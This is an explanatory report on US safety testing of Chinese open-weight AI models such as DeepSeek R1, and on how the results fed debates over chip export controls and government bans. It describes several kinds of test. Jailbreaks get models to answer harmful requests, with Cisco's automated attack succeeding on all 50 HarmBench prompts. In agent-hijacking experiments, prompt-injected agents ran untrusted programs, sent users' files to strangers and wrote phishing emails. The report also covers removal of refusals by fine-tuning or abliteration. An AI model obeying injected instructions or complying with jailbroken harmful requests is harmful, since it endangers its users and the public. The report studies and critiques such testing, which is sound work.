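# Safety test results on Chinese open AI models in US arguments over export controls and government bans

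## What the tests measure and which US policies were at stake

Chinese companies release many of their best AI language models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2025, American AI companies, security firms and the US government have tested the safety of several of these models, especially those of DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. The testers reported that the models give out dangerous biological information, or that well-known wording tricks get them to give harmful answers. Companies, officials and members of Congress then cited such results in arguments over US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and over bans on using Chinese models in government.

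DeepSeek set off the argument on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In October 2022, the US had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and people in the wider American debate had not expected a little-known Chinese lab to come so close to the leading US companies. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) links R1's release to the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, suffered by the chip designer Nvidia. DeepSeek said it had built its model more cheaply, with less energy and without high-end chips. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an early 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says those claims rattled investors because they suggested that many of the supposed advantages of US companies might not exist.

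R1's licence added to the alarm. DeepSeek had released its previous large model, V3, a month earlier with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. It released R1 under the MIT License, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files. Once people had copied the files, neither DeepSeek nor any government could take them back.

### Three ways to use an open-weight model

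A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output for a given input. The weights of an open-weight model are free to download, use and modify. Many people reserve the older term "open-source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, which few do.

The same weights can reach a user by three routes, and a different party sees the user's data on each.

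Most people who tried DeepSeek in early 2025 probably used the company's own app. Software developers can instead use its API, which lets their programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. Either way, DeepSeek receives every prompt, including any document the user pastes into it. According to CSIS's summary, the company's privacy policy provides for storing user data in China under Chinese law. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), an April report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes the same complaint more strongly, saying that the app "siphons data back" to China.

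A permissive licence also lets any cloud company load the weights onto its own machines and sell access to the model. The host then receives the users' data, and DeepSeek need not see any of it, so it matters who the host is. Customers of an American cloud company send their prompts to an American company, but the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei has also marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

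The remaining route is self-hosting, in which users run the model on computers they own or rent, without going through the developer's service. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, uses this route. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Self-hosting a full-size model requires powerful hardware, since DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also published much smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which imitate R1's reasoning and need less computing power. A person who has "DeepSeek" on a laptop almost certainly has one of these.

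So the objection about data depends on how people access the model, and self-hosting resolves it. Other objections apply even when the model is self-hosted. The House committee also accuses the model of covertly censoring and manipulating information, and any such behavior that comes from training remains when the model runs on a US server. No one knows how much of the world's use comes through each means of access. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that people can run open models on any sufficiently powerful machine, so no central source has the full count.

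### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to try to prevent harmful answers. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that the developer trains into the weights, for instance by rewarding the model when it declines to help make a nerve agent. A system-level safeguard is separate software on the server, often a classifier that reads prompts and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. A company that runs its own servers can also monitor accounts for misuse and close them. CSIS describes this kind of control, with limited access and real-time monitoring, as the approach of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

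Anyone who has the weights can undo the model-level safeguard. One method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples in which the model complies. Another is abliteration, in which the user finds the pattern of internal activity that separates refused requests from answered ones, then edits the weights so that the pattern no longer arises. The system-level safeguard does not come with the download, so a self-hosting user has none unless they install one. CAISI tests whether prompts alone can get harmful help from a model, and therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

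| Way of using the model | Who receives the user's data | Who controls system-level safeguards | Who can remove model-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or API | The developer (DeepSeek stores the data in China) | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's server | The host company | The host company | The host company |
| Self-hosting | Nobody else, though a rented machine belongs to a cloud provider | The user | The user |

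The right-hand columns apply to American open-weight models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also mean that a safety score describes a model in a particular set-up, since the same weights may score better behind a company's filters than without them.

### Four meanings of a failed safety test

A model can "fail" safety tests in four ways, which endanger different people. News reports and politicians speak of these failures as if they were the same.

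The simplest failure is that the model answers a plainly harmful request instead of refusing it. Testers measure this with the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests they send that the model answers. A model that answers 10 of 40 has a compliance rate of 25%. In this kind of failure, the model gives the person asking what he wanted, which puts the people he wants to harm at risk.

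The results depend heavily on which requests are in the set and what counts as an answer. CAISI's cyber set has 30 requests on topics such as writing attack code, sabotage and evading defences. Each has an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security engineers ask many of the same technical questions for legitimate reasons. Another AI model grades the responses, and CAISI's published rate is the share it scores as "fully compliant". With 30 requests, a single answer changes that rate by more than three percentage points.

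A model that refuses a plain request may still answer it when the user rewords it as a jailbreak, which is a wording meant to get past the refusal. The user might wrap the request in a story, or tell the model that it is playing a character without rules. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Suppose the model that answered 10 of the 40 requests gets all 40 again, each inside a jailbreak, and now answers 30. The attack success rate is 75%. The potential victims are the same as before, but the jailbreak test also measures how little effort a malicious user needs, at least one who works through prompts and doesn't change the weights.

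Test results depend a good deal on which jailbreak the tester picks. CAISI tries 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and reports the result for the most effective one, so the figure represents an attacker who has tried many and chosen the best. CAISI also measures how much relevant detail the response contains, because a jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help and then produces nothing useful.

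Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files or a web browser. The agent receives its user's instructions and the material it finds along the way as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore hide an instruction in an email or web page and hijack the agent if it reads and obeys the instruction. In the simulated experiments behind CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, hijacked agents downloaded and ran a program from an untrusted address, sent a user's cloud files to a stranger, and wrote personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. In a real office, these actions would harm the user, the employer and their contacts.

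The agents in those experiments ran on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best at resisting such attacks at the time. The results show how much the attack success rate depends on the attacker's persistence. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this particular model on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. On five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25 tries. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%, so the attacks must have failed nearly every time in some scenarios. The average also doesn't reflect how harmful each success is, because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email counts as much as tricking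 it into running malware.

The most serious failure is that a model can provide uplift, meaning that a person can do more with its help than without it. With biological weapons, the potential victims are the general public. Uplift is also the hardest failure to measure, because it is a difference between two groups of people. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with textbooks and the internet, and 20 succeed. Another 100 also have the model, and 26 succeed. The uplift is six percentage points, if the difference is not due to chance. A score on a set of questions cannot provide that number. CAISI's biology test, for example, consists of sensitive questions and scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that answered every question at length but wrongly would look as dangerous as a model can on this test.

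A model that knows little about pathogens gives an attacker little help, even if it refuses nothing. When a model knows a great deal and refuses dependably, the danger depends on whether its weights are open. Refusals keep a closed model's knowledge from most users, but a determined user can remove them from an open-weight model, and the danger he poses then depends almost entirely on what the model knows. Refusals still do some good in an open-weight model, since many people use an app or a hosted copy and would not know how to edit weights. But biosecurity specialists worry most about the skilled and patient attacker, and for him a high rate of compliance with harmful requests adds little to what the open release already allows.

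### Two policies with different targets

Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which should lead them to train weaker models or train the same models later. The October 2022 controls influenced how Chinese companies build models. Meinhardt and colleagues connect them with the spread of designs that save computing power, such as R1's, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step. Chip restrictions cannot withdraw weights that are already on the internet, so they matter for future models. The test result about knowledge and uplift is the most directly relevant to this policy, because whether a model refuses harmful requests depends more on how its developer finished the training than on how many chips the developer had.

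Bans on government use apply to American agencies and their staff. Their main purpose is to protect the government's own data and systems, so the relevant findings are those on where data is sent and the risk of hijacking. Jailbreaking seems to pose little risk to an agency unless members of the public can also use its system. Governments imposed the early restrictions without waiting for safety tests. CSIS reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or barred it from government devices by early 2025 over its handling of data, and that NASA and the US Navy had told their staff not to use DeepSeek. A self-hosted copy would address the objection about data but would still have any vulnerability to hijacking.

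The two policies often appear in the same document. The House Select Committee on the CCP complains about data and censorship, but it also says that DeepSeek appears to have built its model with stolen US technology and American chips. That is an argument for tighter export controls, and it would hold even if the app sent no data to China.

### CAISI's mandate to test Chinese models

Much of the later evidence comes from CAISI, a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. The department created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. The announcement, as reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US science policy, already gave CAISI the job of assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the adoption of foreign ones.

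The following month, the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's general programme for AI, gave a more specific instruction. It directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of their censorship and their alignment with Communist Party talking points. The instruction appears in a chapter on free speech and does not mention weapons or jailbreaks.

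Under a separate item in the plan's chapter on national security, CAISI is to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI in the American economy, including possible backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a developer could trigger later. CAISI is also to compare the capabilities of US and adversary systems and track the adoption of foreign AI. Hijacking tests fit well under this item, but tests of whether a Chinese model refuses questions about pathogens fit less well, because the danger there comes from the user rather than the model's developer. The plan does call for evaluations of chemical, biological and cyber risks, but in partnership with frontier model developers, and it treats the risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will have later.

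NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the summary of the center's first big test of Chinese models in September 2025, describes the mandate more loosely. It says the plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC", and that sentence does not mention talking points or censorship. The broader reading is defensible, given the national security item and the June task list. But CAISI seems to have decided on its own to put jailbreaks among the headline findings, as the plan did not explicitly ask for this.

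In the same plan, the U.S. federal government praises open-weight models in general and says it wants the leading ones to be American. It gives the usual argument for self-hosting, which is that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, with location checks on advanced chips, and for new controls on the component systems of chipmaking machines.

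CAISI has since changed its name again. As of November 2026, NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI", for the administration's preferred term "super intelligence", and still lists assessing adversaries' systems among the center's tasks. The published evaluations of Chinese models carry the older name. The center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. There may therefore be no more published evaluations for a while. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the findings. The center receives $10 million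 a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

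## Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek did worst on its bioweapons tests

The claim that DeepSeek's models freely give out information about biological weapons comes largely from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and began as a remark on a podcast. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk episode dated 5 February, Schneider (2025) interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about chips, espionage and competition with China. Towards the end, Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek.

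In Schneider's transcript, Amodei calls DeepSeek's engineers talented and urges them to take the risks of AI seriously. He also describes Anthropic's national security tests for AI models, some of which check whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. He says DeepSeek's model did the worst of basically any that Anthropic had tested, in that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

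His next sentence, which news reports often left out, was "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might become dangerous later in 2025 or in 2026, because they were improving quickly.

Amodei gave none of the details an outsider would need to check the comparison. He referred first to "the DeepSeek models" and then to "the DeepSeek model", so he could have meant R1, V3 or something earlier, since Anthropic had been following the company for more than a year. He did not say how many questions the test had, or whether they asked for facts, laboratory troubleshooting or whole plans. He gave no scores, did not name the models that did better and did not explain how Anthropic graded the answers. He also did not say whether Anthropic used DeepSeek's API or ran the weights on its own machines, so listeners could not tell whether any filters on DeepSeek's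 servers could have affected the results.

Written accounts of such tests, like statements made on a podcast, often give too little detail about methods for outsiders to interpret the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that benchmarks are the only biorisk tests in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, since they usually come with example questions. Researchers have since drawn up STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to assess three model reports from spring 2025.

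### What the absence of blocks shows

Amodei described a test of whether models can produce rare information, but the result he gave was about refusals, so it does not show how accurate or useful DeepSeek's answers were.

Some of the coverage missed the difference. In a story for the news site Cryptopolitan, *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’ on a critical bioweapons data*, Muchai wrote that DeepSeek had generated uncommon information about bioweapons, and named the model as R1. Amodei had said only that nothing stopped the model from trying. His caveat suggests that he did not think the answers would help an attacker much.

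In its own work, Anthropic also measures how useful a model is to an attacker separately from whether the model refuses. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Another also had a version of Claude from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, so refusals could not affect the outcome. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic does not mention a trial of this kind in any of its statements about DeepSeek.

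### The later written versions

On 6 March, a month after the podcast, Anthropic put the claim in writing in a submission to the White House's science office, which was collecting proposals for the AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. "Most" is weaker than the podcast's "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", so either R1 had refused a few questions or the two statements rest on different tests.

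In the submission, Anthropic also stated Amodei's caveat more firmly, writing that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". Anthropic was more worried about its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which it reported "concerning improvements" in the capacity to support parts of bioweapons development. It used the R1 result to argue that the government should be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American. It also asked for tighter chip controls, but in a separate part of the document that did not draw on the biology result.

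Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy gave the first numbers in June, in a written statement for the House Select Committee on the CCP. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) compared the original R1 and a May update, R1-0528, with several Claude models. One test had 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning. Another set of tests covered the design and acquisition of pandemic pathogens, with a total score out of 100.

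| Model | Released | Weaponization questions refused, of 24 | Score on pandemic pathogens, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | No figure | About 17 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 4 | About 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | No figure | About 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 12 or 13 | Over 80 |

Clark gives 13 and 12 refusals for the Claude 4 models without saying which model had which. If every response other than a refusal counts as compliance, the compliance rate was 83% for R1-0528 and 46% and 50% for the Claude models. The difference is probably real, because two models equally likely to refuse would differ by eight or more refusals only about 3% of the time. Still, the Claude models did not refuse about half of the questions that experts found concerning. Clark calls 50% the "expected" refusal threshold for such content but doesn't explain where that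 figure comes from, and one of the Claude models only just meets it.

These figures don't establish Amodei's original ranking. Clark gives no refusal count for the first R1, the new model when Amodei spoke, or for any model from OpenAI, Google or Meta. He also doesn't say whether the Claude models were tested with Anthropic's system-level safeguards.

The order is reversed on tests of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than three times as high as R1-0528 on the pandemic tests, and on most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests R1-0528 did about as well as, or worse than, the Claude model of October 2024. So the model that refused least could generally also provide the least dangerous information. Clark reports one exception, on the hardest questions of one weaponization test, where the R1 models did better than the latest Claude models and both companies' models did better than human experts.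 He offers no explanation. Claude's refusals might account for the result if the graders counted a refusal as a wrong answer. If they didn't, R1 did better than Claude on some of the most sensitive material, where its willingness to answer would matter most.

Clark went further at the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, displayed an exchange in which DeepSeek agreed to write a blog post promoting anorexia, after Claude had declined the same request. According to the transcript in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Clark replied that DeepSeek tests for alignment with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". That answer is hard to reconcile with the four refusals out of 24. His prepared statement was more careful, calling party doctrine "the main area" in which Anthropic saw evidence of intervention.

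In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) answered the members' follow-up questions that September. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had written that models like Claude "consistently refuse" the requests that R1 answers. Clark repeated the figures of 4, 13 and 12, which contradict her claim, but did not correct her. He also wrote that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". Elsewhere in his answers, he warned that an uninhibited model like R1-0528 could assist people with harmful aims, which is consistent with that statement if the assistance is real but small.

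### How Anthropic's claim merged with Cisco's percentages

A different test of DeepSeek was already in the news when the podcast came out. On 31 January, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, which Fortune (2025) covered two days later. The prompts came from a public collection that includes chemical weapons but also, as SecurityWeek reported, misinformation, harassment and copyright violations. Cisco used an automatic jailbreaking program, so its result was a 100% attack success rate. Anthropic's statements concern biological weapons and don't mention jailbreaking.

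The news site TechCrunch mentioned both tests in one article, and the two were easy to confuse. In an online discussion, at least one person credited Cisco's 100% to "Anthropic's safety tests" before another commenter pointed out the mistake. The merged version is more alarming than either original because it implies that an American laboratory had measured a 100% failure rate on bioweapons questions. Anthropic had published no such measurement. The closest figure it later gave was the 83% for R1-0528.

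CSIS also misreported Cisco's comparison with American models. In its early 2025 commentary, CSIS wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts, when it had failed to block that share. The error made the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek look several times larger than it was.

DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly responded to Anthropic's claim. Around the time Anthropic made the claim, The Wall Street Journal reported that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The Journal tried to reach DeepSeek without success, according to the version of its story on Magzter. In September, Clark was still complaining that DeepSeek had not disclosed what safety testing, if any, it did before a release.

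### Anthropic's expertise and its interests

Anthropic is among the organisations best placed to run such tests. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven leading developers in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants on bioweapons risk. Anthropic's technical report on the Claude 4 models lists ten biological evaluations, on topics from virology to evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

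The company also has sound reasons for keeping its questions private. An attacker could use a list of the questions that most concern experts to decide what to research. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores misleading. Clark makes the second point in his testimony, noting that R1-0528 seemed to be approaching the best American models on some public tests, but Anthropic's private tests showed that it was not.

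These reasons apply to the questions and model answers, but hardly to other details of the tests. Clark gave the number of questions, the exact version of the model and the refusal counts without revealing any of the questions. Anthropic could have published the same details in February, when the claim was getting the most attention.

Amodei had a commercial and a political interest in the subject. In the interview with Schneider, he described DeepSeek as a new competitor to the few companies that can train leading models, and he called for a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that the export rules still allowed. A finding that DeepSeek is careless about bioweapons serves both interests. But he also volunteered that the models were not yet dangerous, said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and played down the difference between open and closed models,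 although Anthropic sells access to closed ones. He probably would have left these points out if he had only wanted to damage a rival.

Critics still suspect Anthropic's motives. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who then accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He still called for chip controls and mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently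 capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic's interests matter mostly because outsiders had to take the February statement on trust. A company chooses which models to test and which results to mention, so it can leave a lopsided impression even if it reports each result honestly. In his September answers, Clark acknowledged that Anthropic's expertise in national security was limited compared with the government's, and he asked for official tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate.

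## The Cisco test in which DeepSeek R1 blocked none of 50 harmful requests

Some readers mistook Cisco's 100% figure for Anthropic's. It came from a small experiment that outsiders can examine much more closely than Anthropic's. Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco bought in 2024. In a blog post on 31 January 2025, they and their university partners named the American models they had compared with R1, and they later described their method in a research paper.

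Cisco's team picked its 50 requests at random from a public collection called HarmBench and ran the same jailbreaking program against R1 and five American models. The program tried many wordings of each request, and a request counted as jailbroken if any of them worked. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

The researchers set every model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one, which makes results easier to reproduce. Cisco called this "the most conservative setting". ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* incorrectly described it as a setting that makes models follow their safety rules as strictly as possible.

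### What HarmBench contains and what counts as a failure

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to make jailbreaking studies comparable. Earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, so nobody could tell which attacks were strongest or which models resisted them best. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote 510 requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. Cisco drew its sample from the 400 requests that do not include an image.

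Half of the collection's 400 requests are short and self-contained. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and the last 100 come with background material. One of these, for example, gives a voter's personal details and asks for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. The collection has seven categories, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons together with drugs. Cisco's sample of 50 requests included six of the seven categories, so most of the 50 probably had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

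Some requests of this kind ask for things that anyone can look up. One of HarmBench's creators spent ten minutes on Google with 20 requests from each of two older collections and could answer about half of them, but none of 20 HarmBench requests that come with background material. HarmBench's short requests follow the pattern of the older collections, so a search engine could probably answer a fair number of them too.

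Under HarmBench's rules, an attack succeeds if the model does what the request asks or clearly tries to. If the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, code that doesn't work still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule so that a model would not look safe merely because it was incompetent. Cisco used software to detect refusals and people to verify the jailbreaks. It reported that every request got "an affirmative answer" from R1, which means R1 at least tried to comply with all 50. Cisco's post contains no examples of the answers, although readers asked for some in the comments.

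A model's results on jailbreaks and on plain requests can differ widely. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request but that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

For the same reason, HarmBench scores from different testers may not be comparable. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models that were given the requests without any jailbreak and scored by a different AI judge. The page also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between strong models. DeepSeek later published its own HarmBench results, which need the same care when compared with other scores.

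### The results for six models

R1 was the only model that blocked nothing, but two American models came close. The table converts Cisco's percentages into counts and adds 95% intervals and p-values. The 95% interval is the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of a difference from R1 at least this large if the two models were equally easy to jailbreak.

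| Model | Weights | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 48 | 96% | 86–100% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73–94% | 0.016 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 32 | 64% | 49–77% | Under 0.00001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 18 | 36% | 23–51% | Under 0.00001 |
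| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Closed | 13 | 26% | 15–40% | Under 0.00001 |

ITPro gives Claude's rate as 26%, apparently by mistake, since the team's paper and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* both give 36%.

R1 could be able to block some harmful requests and still have failed on all 50 in the test. If the program could jailbreak R1 on 92.9% of all such requests, it would succeed on 50 in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.929^50 ≈ 0.025), which is why the interval starts near 93%.

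The p-values assume that every model faced the same 50 requests, so only the requests on which two models differed help compare them. Llama blocked two requests and R1 blocked none. If the two models were equally weak, each of those two blocks was equally likely to come from either model, like a coin toss, and two tosses match half the time. GPT-4o blocked seven, and the chance that seven tosses all match is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. For o1-preview, 37 tosses would have to match, which would happen about once in 69 billion tries. Cisco doesn't say outright that it gave every model the same requests. If each model had its own random sample, the standard exact test gives 0.49 for Llama and 0.012 for GPT-4o, so the conclusion would be the same.

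The gap between R1 and o1-preview is therefore real, at least under this attack. But the data do not show a clear difference between R1 and Llama, then the leading American open-weight model. A larger sample might have. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold, R1 would have had to answer at least six requests that Llama blocked. At Llama's blocking rate of 4%, that would take a sample of about 150 requests. Running all 400 would have cost perhaps $400.

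The numbers for single categories are much weaker evidence still. Claude complied with 87.5% of the cybercrime requests, according to ITPro, which looks like seven out of eight. Eight is also about the average for 50 requests spread over six categories. R1 must have complied with 100% of the chemical and biological requests, since it blocked nothing, and the commenter who distinguished Cisco's test from Anthropic's wrote that Llama and GPT-4o had done equally badly in that category. If the category had eight requests, eight out of eight would fit any true rate from 63% up, which is too wide a range to rank models on weapons questions.

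### How much the attack matters

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment more fully. The researchers attacked the American models with two older jailbreaking programs and seven variants of their own. Attack success rates ranged from 28% to 94% against GPT-4o and from 34% to 96% against Llama, depending on the attack. The paper reports a single result for R1, from the variant that produced most of the percentages in the blog post.

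This weakens the comparison with GPT-4o. An attacker who picked the best variant for GPT-4o would have reached 94%, or 47 of 50 requests. R1 would then have answered only three that GPT-4o blocked, for a p-value of 0.25. It also makes the test a poor way to compare R1 with Llama, because an attack that succeeds nearly every time cannot distinguish a weak model from a very weak one. The paper has no result for R1 under the attack that worked on Llama only 34% of the time, so R1 might have done much worse than Llama under that attack, or about the same.

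The paper also gives o1-preview a rate of 56%, up from the 26% that the blog post gave and newspapers repeated. The rates for the other four American models stayed the same. The change puts o1-preview behind Claude instead of ahead, but R1 still did far worse than either.

### The suggestion that cheap training weakened R1

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning steps; and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

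The experiment did not test whether R1's extra training weakened its safety. The researchers compared finished models from five companies, and R1 differs from each of the others in its data, size, training and its developer's safety work. A proper test would start with V3, since R1 is a refined version of that model, as Techzine pointed out. If V3 had blocked many of the 50 requests and R1 none, the extra training would be the likely cause, but Cisco reported no result for V3.

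The results Cisco did publish don't fit its suggestion well. Cisco says leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet Llama and GPT-4o did almost as badly as R1. And o1-preview, which also reasons in written steps, had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's test. Earlier that month, OpenAI researchers had reported in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning could make a model safer. When they let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero in many cases, though with important exceptions. These results make it hard to blame reasoning itself, but the researchers did not study DeepSeek's training, which could still have made R1 less safe.

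Distillation is an even less plausible cause. Cisco itself says DeepSeek used it to make small models from the full-size R1, so it could hardly have harmed the full-size R1.

Some evidence supports the broader idea that training determines how well a model resists jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and defences and found large differences between model families but no link between size and resistance within a family. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. That finding doesn't show whether the cost of training matters. A reader commenting on Cisco's post argued that DeepSeek had probably put little or no effort into safety, which would explain the result equally well without the reasoning training having done any harm. ITPro reported that no direct evidence linked the training methods to the result. Sabbaghi and colleagues, who presented their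 paper in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, concluded about R1 only that it seems to lack robust guardrails.

### Cisco's interest and the news coverage

Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, and according to its post, the researchers used a method similar to the product's. Cisco also recommends in the post that businesses use "third-party guardrails", meaning protections from a company other than the model's developer. Cisco gains if customers believe that models are unsafe on their own. This interest has little to do with China, since Cisco also published a 96% failure rate for Llama, which helps sell its product nearly as much as R1's 100%.

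The wording of Cisco's post was less balanced than its data. The post says R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance", though Llama blocked only two of the 50 requests. The text names only o1 as a better performer, and the remaining rates appear in a chart.

Some news coverage did not reflect the chart's full results. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview. SecurityWeek gave a range of 36% to 96% for the other four models without saying which was which. Techzine wrote that only Llama came close to R1 and that OpenAI's chatbots had robust guardrails, but GPT-4o had failed on 86% of the requests. Other journalists were more careful. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, mentioned that Llama had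 done almost as badly, and CX Today noted that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

### Other security companies' tests in early 2025

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells AI security and compliance software, released its own test of R1 on the same day as Cisco. Its headline claim was that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. Enkrypt AI (2025) also warned of biased answers, toxic language and insecure code.

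A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. R1 can't fail more than 100% of the time, so o1 must have failed on at most 9% of Enkrypt's requests. If o1 failed on 1% or more, R1's rate could have been anything from 11% to 100%. The choice of comparison model matters just as much. In Cisco's data, R1 was 3.8 times as likely to fail as o1-preview and 1.04 times as likely as Llama. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) compares R1 only with closed models (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3 Opus), so it can't show whether R1 was unusual among open-weight ones. Its summary also switches between them, comparing R1 with Claude on bias, GPT-4o on toxicity and o1 on insecure code.

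One of Enkrypt's figures comes closer to Anthropic's claim about bioweapons. According to BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds*, R1 was 3.5 times as likely as o1 and Claude 3 Opus to produce content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That ratio is much smaller than the 11 in the headline, and it combines four kinds of weapon.

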